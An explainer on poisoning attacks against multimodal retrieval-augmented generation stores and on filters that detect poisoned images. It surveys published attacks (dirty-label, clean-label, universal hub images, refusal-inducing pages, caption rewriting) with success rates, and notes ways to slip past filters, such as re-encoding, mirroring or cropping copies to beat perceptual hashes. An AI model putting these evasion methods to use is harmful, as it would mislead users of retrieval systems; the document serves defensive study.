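# Statistical anomaly and near-duplicate filters for detecting poisoned images in vector stores

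## Poisoned images in a vector store and the text filters adapted to catch them

A vector store is a database that holds images or texts as lists of numbers and returns the items whose numbers lie closest to those of a query. Each list is an embedding, the output of a neural network (an encoder) trained to place similar items close together. Search systems use vector stores to find pictures that match a description. Vector stores also supply AI models with material for their answers, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In multimodal RAG, this material includes images.

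A poisoned image is one that an attacker adds to a vector store so that certain queries will retrieve it and it will mislead the model or the person asking. Anyone who can add images to the store can try this, even without access to the model. An upload form may be enough, or a public web page that the operator copies into the store. Statistical filters look for measurable anomalies, such as a suspicious number of copies or an embedding far from all the others. Their designs draw on filters for poisoned text, and many of the published tests still use text.

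### From upload to answer

*Vis-Poison* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a photograph of a rooster to show how a vision model's attention shifts with its task. The attention spreads over the whole bird when the model writes a caption, and moves to the foot when the model is asked how many toes a rooster has. An attacker could have an image-editing model redraw the foot with the wrong number of toes, then upload the result.

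The operator's software now computes an embedding, in one of two common ways. In caption-based retrieval a model first describes the image in words, and a text encoder embeds the description. In shared-embedding retrieval an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together as in the widely used model CLIP, map pictures and sentences into the same space, so that the system can compare a question with a picture directly. Many stores hold images paired with text and score both parts. Edemacu and Shokri (2026), in *Hidden in the Metadata*, write that score as

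score = α · ⟨query, image⟩ + (1 − α) · ⟨query, text⟩

where the brackets stand for the dot product of two embeddings and α, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the picture. Their own attack leaves every image untouched and rewrites only the captions or tags, with a success rate of up to 91%. A filter that examines images alone has nothing to find there.

The dot product multiplies the matching entries of two embeddings and adds up the results. Cosine similarity divides that sum by the lengths of both embeddings, so that only their directions count:

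cos(q, v) = (q · v) / (‖q‖ ‖v‖)

Let the query be (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. Image A has the embedding (0.8, 0.6), also of length 1, and image B has (3, 0), of length 3. The dot products with the query are 0.96 for A and 1.8 for B, so B ranks first by dot product. A ranks first by cosine similarity, because the cosines are 0.96 for A and 0.6 for B. B's direction is further from the query's, and B has the higher dot product only because its embedding is longer. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries or more, but the arithmetic is the same.

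Some attacks depend on the similarity measure. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested a text attack called Phantom, which tries to make a system refuse every question that contains a trigger word. On Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries, it never succeeded under cosine similarity but succeeded 97% of the time under the dot product. For other attacks, the measure makes little difference. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, planted false texts for chosen questions, and the system gave the false answer 97% of the time with the dot product and 99% with cosine similarity.

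The rooster's embedding is stored in the index, the data structure that makes the search fast. When a query arrives, top-k retrieval scores the stored items against it and returns the k best. Zou and colleagues set k to 5, and Liang and colleagues set it to 1. The model then receives the question and the retrieved items and writes its answer. The attack works only if the rooster reaches the top k and the model bases its answer on the altered foot.

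A small edit to an image barely moves its embedding. Liang and colleagues compared 180 poisoned images with their clean originals. The cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) was below 0.2 for 98.9% of the pairs with shared embeddings and for 88.3% with captions.

### Where a filter can act

A filter that runs at upload can stop a poisoned image before any query retrieves it. However, it can compare the new file only with what the store already holds, so the first of five near-identical images has no near-duplicate to match. *POISONCRAFT* (2025), a study of text poisoning, places duplicate removal before indexing and describes it as common practice in real systems that ingest documents.

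A periodic batch scan of the whole store can compare every item with every other, replay thousands of queries and revisit old decisions. Until the scan runs, though, poisoned images can be retrieved, and heavy processing of each image takes a long time across a large store. In *Poisoned-MRAG*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) needed about 23 hours on four A100 graphics processors to run one generative clean-up method over the images of a store with 335,135 entries.

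The last point at which to filter is after retrieval, when only k items remain and the query is known. *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) and *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025) both filter texts at this point by their statistical properties. The second uses a light machine-learning detector that needs no extra call to a language model. Speed matters here because a user is waiting. The small sample is a harder problem, since with k = 5 a filter has very little data for estimating what is normal.

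Zhang and colleagues tested TrustRAG, a text defence that groups the retrieved texts by similarity, discards suspicious groups, and then has the model weigh the remaining texts against its own knowledge. On Natural Questions, it cut the success rate of the PoisonedRAG attack from 62% to 5% and flagged only 3% of the clean texts. When they added five more correct texts per question to the store, the share of clean texts flagged rose to 94%. The added texts all began with the question, as the poisoned ones did, which probably made the clean texts look like a coordinated set.

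### Measuring a filter

Two rates describe what a filter does to individual items:

recall = poisoned items flagged / all poisoned items

false positive rate = clean items flagged / all clean items

Zhang and colleagues report the false negative rate, which is one minus recall. The meaning of "recall" varies in this literature. In PoisonedRAG it means the share of planted texts that retrieval brings back, so a high value is good for the attacker. In Poisoned-MRAG it means the chance that retrieval brings back the correct item.

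Even a filter with a low false positive rate can give a reviewer many more clean pairs to check than poisoned ones. One of the stores that Liu and colleagues attacked holds 481,782 image-text pairs. At a false positive rate of 1%, a filter would flag about 4,800 clean pairs, while an attacker who plants five pairs for each of 50 queries adds 250 poisoned ones.

ASR-R, the attack success rate at retrieval, measures how well poisoned items reach the top k. ASR-G, the attack success rate at generation, is the share of target queries for which the model gives the attacker's answer. Liu and colleagues compute ASR-G after real retrieval from the poisoned store, while Liang and colleagues compute it by giving the poisoned image directly to the model. Liang and colleagues also report a separate end-to-end rate for cases where both retrieval and generation succeed, which was 40% to 65% on stores of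 30,000 entries. This end-to-end rate is the one comparable to Liu and colleagues' ASR-G. Retrieval success was lower in a larger store. With a CLIP encoder and COCO photographs, the poisoned image came first for 89% of queries in a store of 1,000 images and for 67% in a store of 30,000.

High recall does not guarantee a low ASR-G. Zou and colleagues varied how many of the five texts given to the model were poisoned and recorded how often it gave the attacker's answer. These are their figures for the version of the attack that needs no knowledge of the retriever, on three sets of questions:

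| Poisoned texts among the five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Recall alone does not show how well a filter stops an attack, so a test should also report ASR-G with the filter running. If a filter removes four of the five poisoned texts for every question, its recall is 80%, but the attack still works about half the time. A filter that removes all five texts for four out of five questions and none for the other has the same recall, but the attack works for only about a fifth of the questions. Image attacks can also survive partial removal. In one store, Liu and colleagues still got the attacker's answer for 54% of queries after duplicate removal had left a single copy of each planted image.

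### Perplexity and duplicate filters for text

PoisonedRAG introduced the two tests that later work on RAG poisoning repeats. Zou and colleagues chose 100 questions from each of three datasets, whose stores held between 2.7 and 8.8 million texts, and planted five false texts per question. The first part of each planted text makes retrieval likely, and the second, written by GPT-4, states the false answer. In the black-box version, where the attacker knows nothing about the retriever, the first part is the question itself. In the white-box version, the attacker has the retriever's parameters and searches for words that raise the similarity score, which can produce gibberish such as "someone doing se se come out sounded".

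Perplexity filtering aims at gibberish of this kind. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens before it, and the perplexity of a text of n tokens is

PPL = exp( −(1/n) · Σ ln p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens) )

A text's perplexity is 10 if the model gives every token a probability of one in ten, and 1,000 if that probability is one in a thousand. The filter drops every text whose perplexity exceeds a threshold.

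Zou and colleagues scored all the clean and planted texts by perplexity and plotted recall against the false positive rate for every threshold. Thresholds that caught most of the planted texts also flagged a large share of the clean ones. White-box texts were slightly easier to separate from clean texts than black-box texts, which consist of an ordinary question and fluent prose. It is unclear where the perplexities came from, because the paper names cl100k_base, from OpenAI's tiktoken library, as the model that supplied them, but cl100k_base is a tokeniser, which cuts text into tokens and assigns no probabilities.

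Later tests support the result for fluent poison. Using the language model Llama 2, Zhang and colleagues found that the filter missed every black-box text on Natural Questions. The attack succeeded 60% of the time with the filter and 62% without a defence. Their false positive rate of zero is less informative than it looks, because they appear to have counted only retrieved texts and not the whole store. The detection accuracy they report, 0.04, matches the share of clean texts among those retrieved.

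How well a filter catches garbled poison depends mostly on its threshold. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) tested two thresholds. In one test against the white-box attack, the first cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 6%, while the second cut it only to 94%. Against the black-box attack, even the first threshold left the success rate at 64% in one test and 98% in another. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) proposes splitting each text in two and scoring the halves separately, so that a fluent half cannot offset the score of a garbled one, and then checking how similar the texts are to one another.

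Duplicate filtering is simpler. The filter computes a hash h of every text, a short fingerprint, and removes a text whenever

h(text) = h(another text in the store)

Zou and colleagues filtered out exact copies using SHA-256, a cryptographic function that turns any input into 256 bits and gives an unrelated result if a single character changes. The attack's success rates were the same with and without the filter on all three datasets and for both versions of the attack, for example 97% in both cases on Natural Questions. GPT-4 had worded each false text differently, so there were no exact copies to remove. This result does not show how well the filter would work against an attacker who pastes the same text many times.

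### Why images need other filters

Neither filter transfers to images unchanged. Perplexity relies on text having an order and a fixed vocabulary, and on language models that already produce the probabilities. An image is a grid of colour values with no natural reading order, and an encoder such as CLIP outputs an embedding but no probability for the image. Some generative image models can supply a likelihood or a substitute for one, but none is standard for this purpose, and scores from different models are not on a common scale. Fluent poison may also be a problem for images, because the altered rooster is an ordinary photograph except for its foot, much as the planted texts were ordinary prose except for the false answer.

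Exact hashing misses re-encoded copies of an image. If someone saves a photograph again at a different JPEG quality, the two pictures look the same, but their SHA-256 hashes don't match. An attacker can defeat the hash on text just as easily by adding a space. But websites routinely resize and recompress images, so the filter misses innocent copies as well as hostile ones.

Four types of image filter replace these two text filters. Perceptual hashes replace the cryptographic fingerprint with a short bit string computed from an image's appearance, so near-duplicates get strings that differ in only a few positions. Density filters measure how close an embedding's nearest neighbours are and flag tight clumps or isolated points. Norm and likelihood filters are the most similar to perplexity because they score each image individually, using either the length of its embedding or a generative model's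 estimate of its probability. Retrieval-count filters run many queries against the store and flag hubs, which are items that appear in the top k results for unusually many queries.

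## What traces different attacks leave for a filter

Each of these filters detects a different trace, and most attacks leave only one or two. Which traces an attack leaves depends mainly on how many images the attacker plants for each query and how many queries each image has to match. A hash can easily find five copies of one photograph. A single image aimed at a single query has no copies or planted neighbours to detect. An image that must be retrieved for every query has to behave unlike any ordinary image in the store.

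Papers that introduce an attack usually measure whether it works and whether a few known defences stop it. They rarely measure the trace it leaves, so filter builders often have to infer it from how the attacker makes the images.

### Copies of one image

Liu and colleagues attacked systems in which the user submits a picture and a question about it. In their example, the user submits a picture of the White House and asks which building it is, and the attacker wants the system to answer "Buckingham Palace". In the simpler of their two attacks, which they call dirty-label, the attacker stores the user's own picture with a false description. No other picture can match the query better, so the attacker needs no access to the retriever. For each query, the attacker plants five such pairs, all with the same picture but each with a different paraphrase of the description. Every paraphrase opens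 with the user's question.

The test used 50 queries on InfoSeek, a collection of picture questions that require encyclopaedic knowledge, with a store of 481,782 pairs. The system retrieved three pairs per query, and all three were planted every time. Averaged over eight commercial and open models, ASR-G was 0.98 on InfoSeek and 0.94 on a second store, OVEN. These figures assume that the attacker knows exactly which picture the user will submit. That is plausible for a famous press photograph, but a tourist's own snapshot of the White House would not match the attacker's picture perfectly.

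The attack leaves five identical image files for each query, and Liu and colleagues confirmed that an exact hash can find them. The five texts paired with the images differ, so the filter has to hash the image file alone. It will find no exact match if it compares whole image-text pairs or embeddings that combine image and text.

### Several altered images for one query

A moderator who compares a picture with its description could catch the dirty-label attack, because the picture shows one building and the text names another. The second attack, called clean-label, should pass this check because the attacker has an image generator draw the false description, so the picture and text agree. The generated picture may look little like the user's, so the attacker changes its pixels slightly until the embedding of the picture and text together is close to that of the query. This step requires the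 retriever's parameters.

The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change that the attacker allows to any pixel value. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so ε = 8/255 lets each value move by at most 8 steps. At ε = 32/255, ASR-G averaged 0.90 on InfoSeek and 0.86 on OVEN over the same eight models. Liu and colleagues also varied the budget, using only one of the models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

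| ε | InfoSeek ASR-R | InfoSeek ASR-G | OVEN ASR-R | OVEN ASR-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no change | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| 8/255 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| 16/255 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| 32/255 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

Most of the attack's gain comes from the smallest noise budget. An attacker worried about a pixel-noise filter can cut the noise to a quarter and still get the false answer for 74% of InfoSeek queries.

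All five image files differ, so an exact hash finds nothing. But all five pairs aim at the same query, and their embeddings should therefore lie close to one another. How close depends on how near they come to the query. If two embeddings both have cosine similarity c with the query, the angle between them is at most twice the angle from either one to the query, and so

cos(v₁, v₂) ≥ 2c² − 1

For c = 0.95, this guarantees a similarity of at least 0.8 between the two planted items, which would make a tight clump in most stores. For c = 0.7, the guaranteed minimum is about zero. This matters when users search with text alone, because CLIP often gives a photograph and its caption a cosine of only about 0.3. Several images can therefore rank at the top for the same sentence without being near-neighbours.

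A density filter should examine the same combined embedding of picture and text that the store uses for ranking. Liu and colleagues brought this combined embedding close to the query, and their attack worked less well when they optimised the picture's embedding alone. The picture embeddings may be further apart than the combined ones.

An operator can force the attacker to plant more images by setting the system to retrieve more items, and a larger group should be easier for a density filter to find. With five planted pairs per query, the clean-label attack's success dropped sharply once the system retrieved more than five items, because genuine pairs then reached the model too. With ten planted pairs, ASR-R and ASR-G stayed near 1.00 at every setting tested.

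*Spa-VLM* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that the attacker knows the user's picture. The attacker collects other pictures of the same subject and sorts their embeddings into clusters. The attacker then takes pictures of something else, alters each one so that its embedding moves towards the centre of a cluster, and plants them in the store. With five planted entries per question, the attack succeeded for 87% of questions on Encyclopedic-VQA, whose store holds 2 million entries, and for 83% on a version of InfoSeek with 100,000 entries.

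Poisoned images aimed at several centres should form a looser group than those aimed at one query. The centres also lie, by construction, among genuine pictures of the subject. If the store holds hundreds of photographs of the Eiffel Tower, five more embeddings in that region will hardly change the local density, but five might stand out for a rare animal with only two photographs. These inferences from the attack's design suggest that a density filter would do worse against this attack than against clean-label poisoning, and worst for popular subjects.

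### One image for one query or one topic

An attacker who plants a single image leaves no copies or group of planted images for a filter to find. *PoisonedEye* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed that one planted sample can be enough to control the answer to a chosen query, and extended the attack to a whole class of queries.

*MM-POISONRAG* (Ha, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) measured how much such an attack gains from access to the retriever. The system ranked images by their similarity to the user's typed question. In the weaker version of the attack, a language model wrote a false caption and an image generator drew it. On MultimodalQA, a set of questions that need an image to answer, the planted image ranked first for 36% of questions and the system gave the attacker's answer for 22%. When the attacker also altered the pixels to suit the retriever, the figures rose to 89% and 57%.

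The weaker version leaves almost no trace. The picture is an ordinary product of an image generator, it contains no adversarial noise, and its embedding lies where you would expect for a picture of that subject. The altered version is easier to detect because its similarity scores are unusually high. Ha and colleagues found that poisoned images had a 31% higher similarity to the query than the true images on MultimodalQA, and 41% higher on a second set of questions, WebQA. A filter that runs after retrieval could flag scores above the range of genuine images. However, the attacker only needs to outrank the best genuine image, and could stop altering the picture once it does.

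Shereen, Ristea and colleagues (2025), in *One Pic is All it Takes*, attacked stores of document-page screenshots that users search by typing a question. Their attacker takes a page that is relevant to no query and alters it within a budget of 8/255. They compared three retrievers. CLIP-L is a large version of CLIP, GME is a newer retriever built on a vision-language model, and ColPali stores many embeddings per page and adds up the best match for each piece of the query. The figures below are the shares of targeted queries for which the planted page ranked first or in the top five, in a store of 1,000 pages about artificial intelligence. The ranges cover three answering models.

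| Queries targeted | CLIP-L, first | ColPali, first | GME, first | CLIP-L, top 5 | ColPali, top 5 | GME, top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.00 | 0.40–0.60 | 0.60–0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80–1.00 | 1.00 |
| Five on one topic | 0.80–0.88 | 0.12–0.20 | 0.20–0.24 | 0.80–0.92 | 0.56–0.72 | 0.56–0.68 |
| All | 0.90–0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.05–0.06 | 0.13–0.19 |

In a second store, which held pages from restaurant companies' sustainability reports, all three retrievers ranked the planted page first every time when the attack targeted one query.

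The planted page never came up for queries the attacker had not targeted. A filter that replays thousands of queries and counts what they retrieve would therefore record nothing unusual, unless those queries include the targeted one.

A single-query attack does not always need pixel noise either. Shereen and colleagues also asked two commercial models to draw an image for the chosen question and answer, and the resulting images contained readable text. The Gemini 2.5 Flash images ranked first every time with CLIP-L and GME but were not very good at producing the attacker's answer. The GPT-5 images produced it more reliably but ranked first only 20% to 40% of the time. A filter that looks for adversarial noise would probably pass both kinds, because their false content is plainly visible, like the altered rooster in Vis-Poison.

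Users phrase the same request in different ways, which weakens these attacks in practice. Lazzaro, Mura and colleagues address this problem in *Poison once, fool many*. Their attack, Collisio, generates many rewordings of the target query and alters one image, which can be unrelated to the query's subject, to match them all. A successful attack would raise the image's retrieval count among rewordings of one request, but not across a broad set of queries. A counting filter would need several phrasings of that request in its test set to detect the image, and a set built to cover as many topics as possible may contain only one.

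Lazzaro and colleagues also found that JPEG compression can greatly weaken the attack. The altered pixels are evidently fragile, so recompressing such an image may shift its embedding more than recompressing an ordinary photograph would, and a filter could measure that shift.

### One image for every query

An attacker who wants to disrupt the whole system needs an image that is retrieved for every query. CLIP makes this easier because it places image and text embeddings in separate regions of the space, leaving a distance, known as the modality gap, between ordinary images and text queries. If the attacker moves one image's embedding towards the text region, that image can match all the queries better than the images that actually answer them.

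Ha and colleagues used this gap in what they call a globalized poisoning attack. They started from random noise instead of a photograph, moved its embedding towards the average of the queries, and added a caption claiming that the image is relevant to any question. Five such entries, made with access only to the retriever, cut the share of true images that reached the model from 83% to 1.6% on MultimodalQA and from 60% to zero on WebQA.

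Another version of the attack uses a single entry and requires full access to the retriever, the model that answers, and the reranker, a model that reorders the retrieved items by relevance. Its results varied widely. On MultimodalQA, with Qwen-VL-Chat answering and no reranking, correct answers fell from 56% to 1.6%. When LLaVA did both the answering and the reranking, and reranked by the images alone, they fell from 51% to 23%. When LLaVA reranked and Qwen-VL-Chat answered, they fell only from 50% to 47%. In these tests, a single image reliably disabled the system only when the attacker had to deceive one model rather than two different ones.

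In the universal attack of Shereen and colleagues, the planted page makes the model refuse to answer. They prepared the page with 80% of the queries and tested it on the rest. It ranked first for at least 90% of the test queries with CLIP-L and for none with ColPali or GME. In the second store, the rate was 71% to 73% with CLIP-L, at most 5% with ColPali, and zero with GME. Their embedding plots suggest a reason for the difference. With CLIP-L, the queries form a separate cluster that one image can get close to, while with ColPali and GME, queries and pages are mixed together and no single point is close to every query. ColPali's scoring also helps it resist the attack. When Shereen and colleagues replaced the best match for each piece of the query with an average, the planted page ranked first for 25% of queries.

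A universal attack is designed to get its image retrieved for as many queries as possible, so it necessarily leaves a high retrieval count. In a store of 1,000 pages, the average page comes first for 0.1% of queries, but the planted page came first for more than 90%. An image retrieved this often is called an adversarial hub. The attacker can lower the count only by targeting fewer queries.

A second possible trace is that an image embedding that has moved towards the text region has left the region where the other images lie, so a filter that compares images only with images might find it isolated. Ha and colleagues, however, argue that simple outlier detection would fail because their single-query and global attacks place images in different parts of the space. Their evidence is a plot of the embeddings, not a test of an outlier detector, and the same plot shows the global images being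 drawn towards the queries, a displacement that such a detector could measure. If the attacker plants five global images that all aim at the same average query, they may also be close to one another but far from the rest of the store. A filter that looks only at the distance to the single nearest neighbour could then miss them.

Two other checks failed in a trial by Ha and colleagues, who set each threshold to flag 5% of clean items. A filter for images that do not match their captions caught none of the poisoned entries. The global images in particular matched their captions well, because the attack had moved them towards text. A detector that combined caption perplexity with a test for pixel noise caught 7% to 10% of the single-query entries and 3% to 4% of the global ones, slightly below the 5% rate for clean items.

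### A real image with a false caption

MM-MEPA, a caption-only attack by Edemacu and Shokri, generates many candidate captions that contain the false claim, discards those whose embeddings are too far from the image's, and keeps the one closest to the query. The attacker does not need to know which retriever or model the system uses.

The attack's success rate peaked at 91% on MultimodalQA with the retriever SigLIP, which found the true image for only 15% of questions even before the attack. With the three other retrievers, which all worked much better on clean data, the attack succeeded for 37% to 53% of questions. On WebQA the highest rate was 66.7%. Filtering the candidates also made the distribution of image-caption similarity almost identical for false and true captions, so a consistency check could not separate them.

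An attacker who edits the caption of an existing entry leaves nothing for an image filter to find. The threat model of Edemacu and Shokri also allows the attacker to add a new entry. If that entry reuses an image from the store, the store holds two copies of the image with different captions, and an exact hash would match them. Many innocent entries also share an image, so the useful signal is probably a pair of copies whose captions contradict each other, and finding such a pair requires comparing the captions.

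The danger from false captions also depends on how the store ranks its entries. Ha and colleagues studied a system that ranks by image alone. When they attached false captions to the original images, the model gave the attacker's answer for only 5% of questions, and the share of correct answers did not fall. Yu and colleagues likewise found that text-only poisoning succeeded at most 2% of the time in a system that first searches by picture. Operators whose ranking gives weight to captions have more reason to monitor caption edits.

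Published tests confirm only some of these traces, and the rest follow from how the attacker makes the images:

| Attack | Images planted | Trace confirmed by a test | Trace inferred from the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label, Liu and colleagues | Five per query | Copies | Dense group |
| Clean-label, Liu and colleagues | Five per query | No exact copies | Dense group |
| Spa-VLM, Yu and colleagues | Five per question | Not tested | Loose group, hard to find among many genuine images |
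| PoisonedEye, Zhang and colleagues | One per query or class | Not tested | Isolated point at most |
| Collisio, Lazzaro and colleagues | One per topic | Not tested | Isolated point at most; high retrieval count only among rewordings |
| Single-query, Ha and colleagues | One per query | Unusually high similarity to the query | Isolated point if the attacker alters the pixels, otherwise none |
| Targeted, Shereen and colleagues | One per query or topic | No retrieval for other queries | Isolated point at most |
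| Universal with CLIP-L, Shereen and colleagues | One for all queries | High retrieval count | Isolated point |
| Universal with ColPali or GME, Shereen and colleagues | One for all queries | No high retrieval count, because the attack mostly fails | Unclear |
| Global, Ha and colleagues | One or five for all queries | High retrieval count | Isolated point, or an isolated group if there are five |
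| Edited caption, Edemacu and Shokri | None | Not tested | None in the image |
| New entry with an existing image, Edemacu and Shokri | One per query | Not tested | Copies |

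## Finding copies with cryptographic and perceptual hashes

Exact hashing finds copies with the least computation. The operator computes the SHA-256 value of every image file and looks for repeated values. The chance that two different files share a value is negligible, so the filter needs no threshold and produces no false matches. It finds only byte-identical files, so it misses re-encoded copies.

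### Removing identical files

Liu and colleagues tested exact hashing against both of their attacks. They computed the SHA-256 hash of each image in the store and removed image-text pairs whose image was a repeat. The attacker had planted five pairs per query, the system retrieved three, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the answers.

| Attack and store | ASR-R, no filter | ASR-R, filter | ASR-G, no filter | ASR-G, filter | Correct answers, no filter | Correct answers, filter |
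|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-label, InfoSeek | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Clean-label, OVEN | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Dirty-label, InfoSeek | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Dirty-label, OVEN | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.12 |

The filter had no effect on the clean-label attack. The image generator produced no duplicates, though Liu and colleagues had thought it might.

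In the dirty-label attack, all five planted pairs for a query contain the user's own picture, so the filter removed four and left one. Liu and colleagues define ASR-R as the share of planted pairs among those retrieved, so one planted pair in three slots gives an ASR-R of 0.33. The remaining pair must have been retrieved for practically every query, or the model could hardly have given the attacker's answer 78% of the time on OVEN. The other two slots now held genuine pairs, which helped a good deal on InfoSeek and very little on OVEN. Without any attack, the same model answered 96% of the InfoSeek questions and 82% of the OVEN questions correctly.

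Even this partial success depends on the attacker not trying to hide the copies. If the attacker saved each of the five at a different JPEG quality, SHA-256 would match none of them and ASR-R should return to 1.00. A perceptual hash is the obvious remedy, but Liu and colleagues did not test one.

### How a perceptual hash works

pHash is a common perceptual hash that produces 64 bits. Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye (2021), in *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, describe how it works:

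1. Convert the image to shades of grey, blur it and shrink it to 32 × 32 pixels.
2. Apply the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which JPEG compression also uses. It turns the 32 × 32 brightness values into 32 × 32 coefficients, each of which measures how strongly one wave pattern is present in the image.
3. Skip the first row and the first column of coefficients and keep the next eight of each. These 64 coefficients describe the broad areas of light and dark.
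4. Find the median of the 64 coefficients. Write 1 for each coefficient above it and 0 for the others.
5. Count the positions at which two hashes differ. This is their Hamming distance, and the images match if it is no greater than a threshold T.

For a k × k image X, the transform in step 2 is

C = M X Mᵀ, with Mᵢⱼ = √(2/k) · Λᵢ · cos( (π/k)(j + ½) i )

where i and j run from 0 to k − 1, Λ₀ is 1/√2 and every other Λᵢ is 1.

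A small example with four coefficients shows why the bits are stable. Let the coefficients be 12, −3, 5 and 1. Their median is 3, so the hash is 1010. Recompression might change the coefficients to 11.6, −2.8, 4.7 and 1.2, which gives the same hash. Doubling the contrast doubles every coefficient and the median, so no bit changes. Brightening the whole image affects only the first coefficient, which pHash discards in step 3. A bit flips only when its coefficient crosses the median, and the bits whose coefficients are closest to the median flip first.

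PDQ, which Facebook (now Meta) published in 2019, produces a 256-bit hash. According to Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019), PDQ owes much to pHash but is a separate algorithm built from scratch. It reduces the image to 64 × 64 pixels, applies the same transform, keeps 16 × 16 coefficients and compares each with their median. The reduction takes weighted averages over small blocks, which is slow for large photographs, so pkg.go.dev's *gopdq* (2026), a Go version of PDQ, tells users to shrink images to at most 512 × 512 pixels first.

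PDQ also gives each image a quality score, which is low for images too uniform to hash reliably. PDQ's developers recommend a threshold of 30 differing bits or fewer for a confident match, according to *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (Dalins, Wilson and Boudry, 2019), a test by the Australian Federal Police and Monash University. Two random hashes would differ in 128 bits on average.

### Which edits keep a copy within the threshold

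Dalins and colleagues applied a set of edits to 225,887 images from ten police investigations and compared each edited image's hash with the original's. Changing the file format left 99.96% of the images within distance 30, and about 95% had exactly the same hash. Adding short text in a corner usually changed fewer than 10 bits of the hash. Thumbnails 256 pixels long almost always matched, but at 32 pixels the hash became unreliable. Adding an opaque logo a quarter as long as the image's shorter side pushed just over half of the images past the threshold.

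Cropping had a much larger effect. Removing less than 5% of an image was enough to push the distance above 30, and removing about 20% brought it close to the distances between unrelated images. Rotating an image by more than about five degrees had a similar effect.

McKeown and Buchanan (2023), in *Hamming distributions of popular perceptual hashing techniques*, ran a comparable test on 250,000 Flickr photographs. They included NeuralHash, a 96-bit hash that Apple built from a neural network. The table shows their averages converted to the number of bits each edit changed.

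| Edit | pHash (64 bits) | PDQ (256 bits) | NeuralHash (96 bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG at 30% quality | 0.3 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Enlarging by half | 0.1 | 6 | 0.3 |
| 96-pixel thumbnail | 2 | 18 | 8 |
| Small watermark | 8 | 26 | 5 |
| Cropping 5% from each side | 11 | 83 | 6 |
| Black border of 30 pixels | 17 | 101 | 7 |
| Mirror image | 31 | 127 | 27 |

A perceptual hash would easily match five copies of the user's picture that differ only in compression or size. The attacker could avoid the match by using any photo editor to mirror one copy, add a border to another and crop a third. PDQ at its recommended threshold would miss most of these. None of these tests address whether the edited copies would still rank first. That seems likely for mild edits, because encoders such as CLIP are supposed to respond much more to what a picture shows than to its exact framing.

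To catch flipped or rotated copies, the operator can use PDQ's software to compute the hashes an image would have after a flip or a 90-degree turn. These extra hashes help less with cropping. When Dalins and colleagues tried them on cropped images, the closest hash was still about 57 bits away on average. They would have needed a threshold near 60, with more false matches and slower searches. McKeown and Buchanan suggest preprocessing images to handle borders and mirroring before hashing.

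### How many unrelated images match

A threshold loose enough to match cropped copies will also match some unrelated images. If the bits of two 64-bit hashes were independent and random, the chance of a distance of 10 or less would be

P(d ≤ 10) = Σ C(64, i) / 2⁶⁴, for i = 0 to 10, ≈ 1.0 × 10⁻⁸

where C(64, i) is the number of ways to choose i positions out of 64. That is one pair in 100 million, which sounds safe. But a store of one million images contains

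1,000,000 × 999,999 / 2 ≈ 500 billion pairs

so about 5,000 pairs would match by chance. An operator who checks only new uploads has an easier task, because each upload forms just one million pairs with the store. Even so, about one upload in a hundred would match something.

Hashes of real photographs match more often than random bits. Jain and colleagues compared 500,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with a database of 100,000 others. The table compares their pHash results with the random case. The photograph rates for thresholds 6 and 10 are calculated from their estimates of how many images a messaging service would wrongly flag each day.

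| Threshold | Chance pairs among a million random hashes | Random hashes matching one of 100,000 | Photographs matching one of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 0.00005% | about 0.04% |
| 10 | 5,000 | 0.1% | about 2.3% |
| 14 | 1.8 million | 30% | 73% |

Part of the gap arises because pHash thresholds at the median, so every hash has exactly 32 ones and the distance between any two hashes is always even. This alone raises the chance of a distance of 10 or less to about 2.3 in 100 million.

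Similar layouts can also bias the bits of a perceptual hash. Photographers tend to put the sky at the top and the subject in the middle, so the same coefficients are often large. Dalins and colleagues found that some PDQ bits were biased towards 0 or 1 within a single collection, and that this bias shrank when they combined several collections. They give passport photographs as an example of images with a common layout. Shared decoration can also make hashes more alike. When McKeown and Buchanan put a black border around every photograph, the average pHash distance between unrelated images fell from 31 to 27 bits, though NeuralHash distances hardly changed.

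Some apparent false matches may be real copies. Jain and colleagues revised their figures after reviewers pointed out duplicates in ImageNet, and their semi-automatic clean-up may have missed a few. McKeown and Buchanan removed only exact duplicates from their million Flickr images, so the closest "unrelated" pairs in their data may be versions of the same photograph.

Longer hashes greatly reduce chance matches. Two random 256-bit hashes have about a 1 in 10³⁸ probability of being at a distance of 30 or less, so PDQ at its recommended threshold should produce almost no matches by chance. But the random model predicts match rates poorly at looser thresholds. At a distance of 70, a random hash would match one of 100,000 entries about once in 80 million tries, while Jain and colleagues found a match for about 0.02% of photographs, more than 10,000 times as often.

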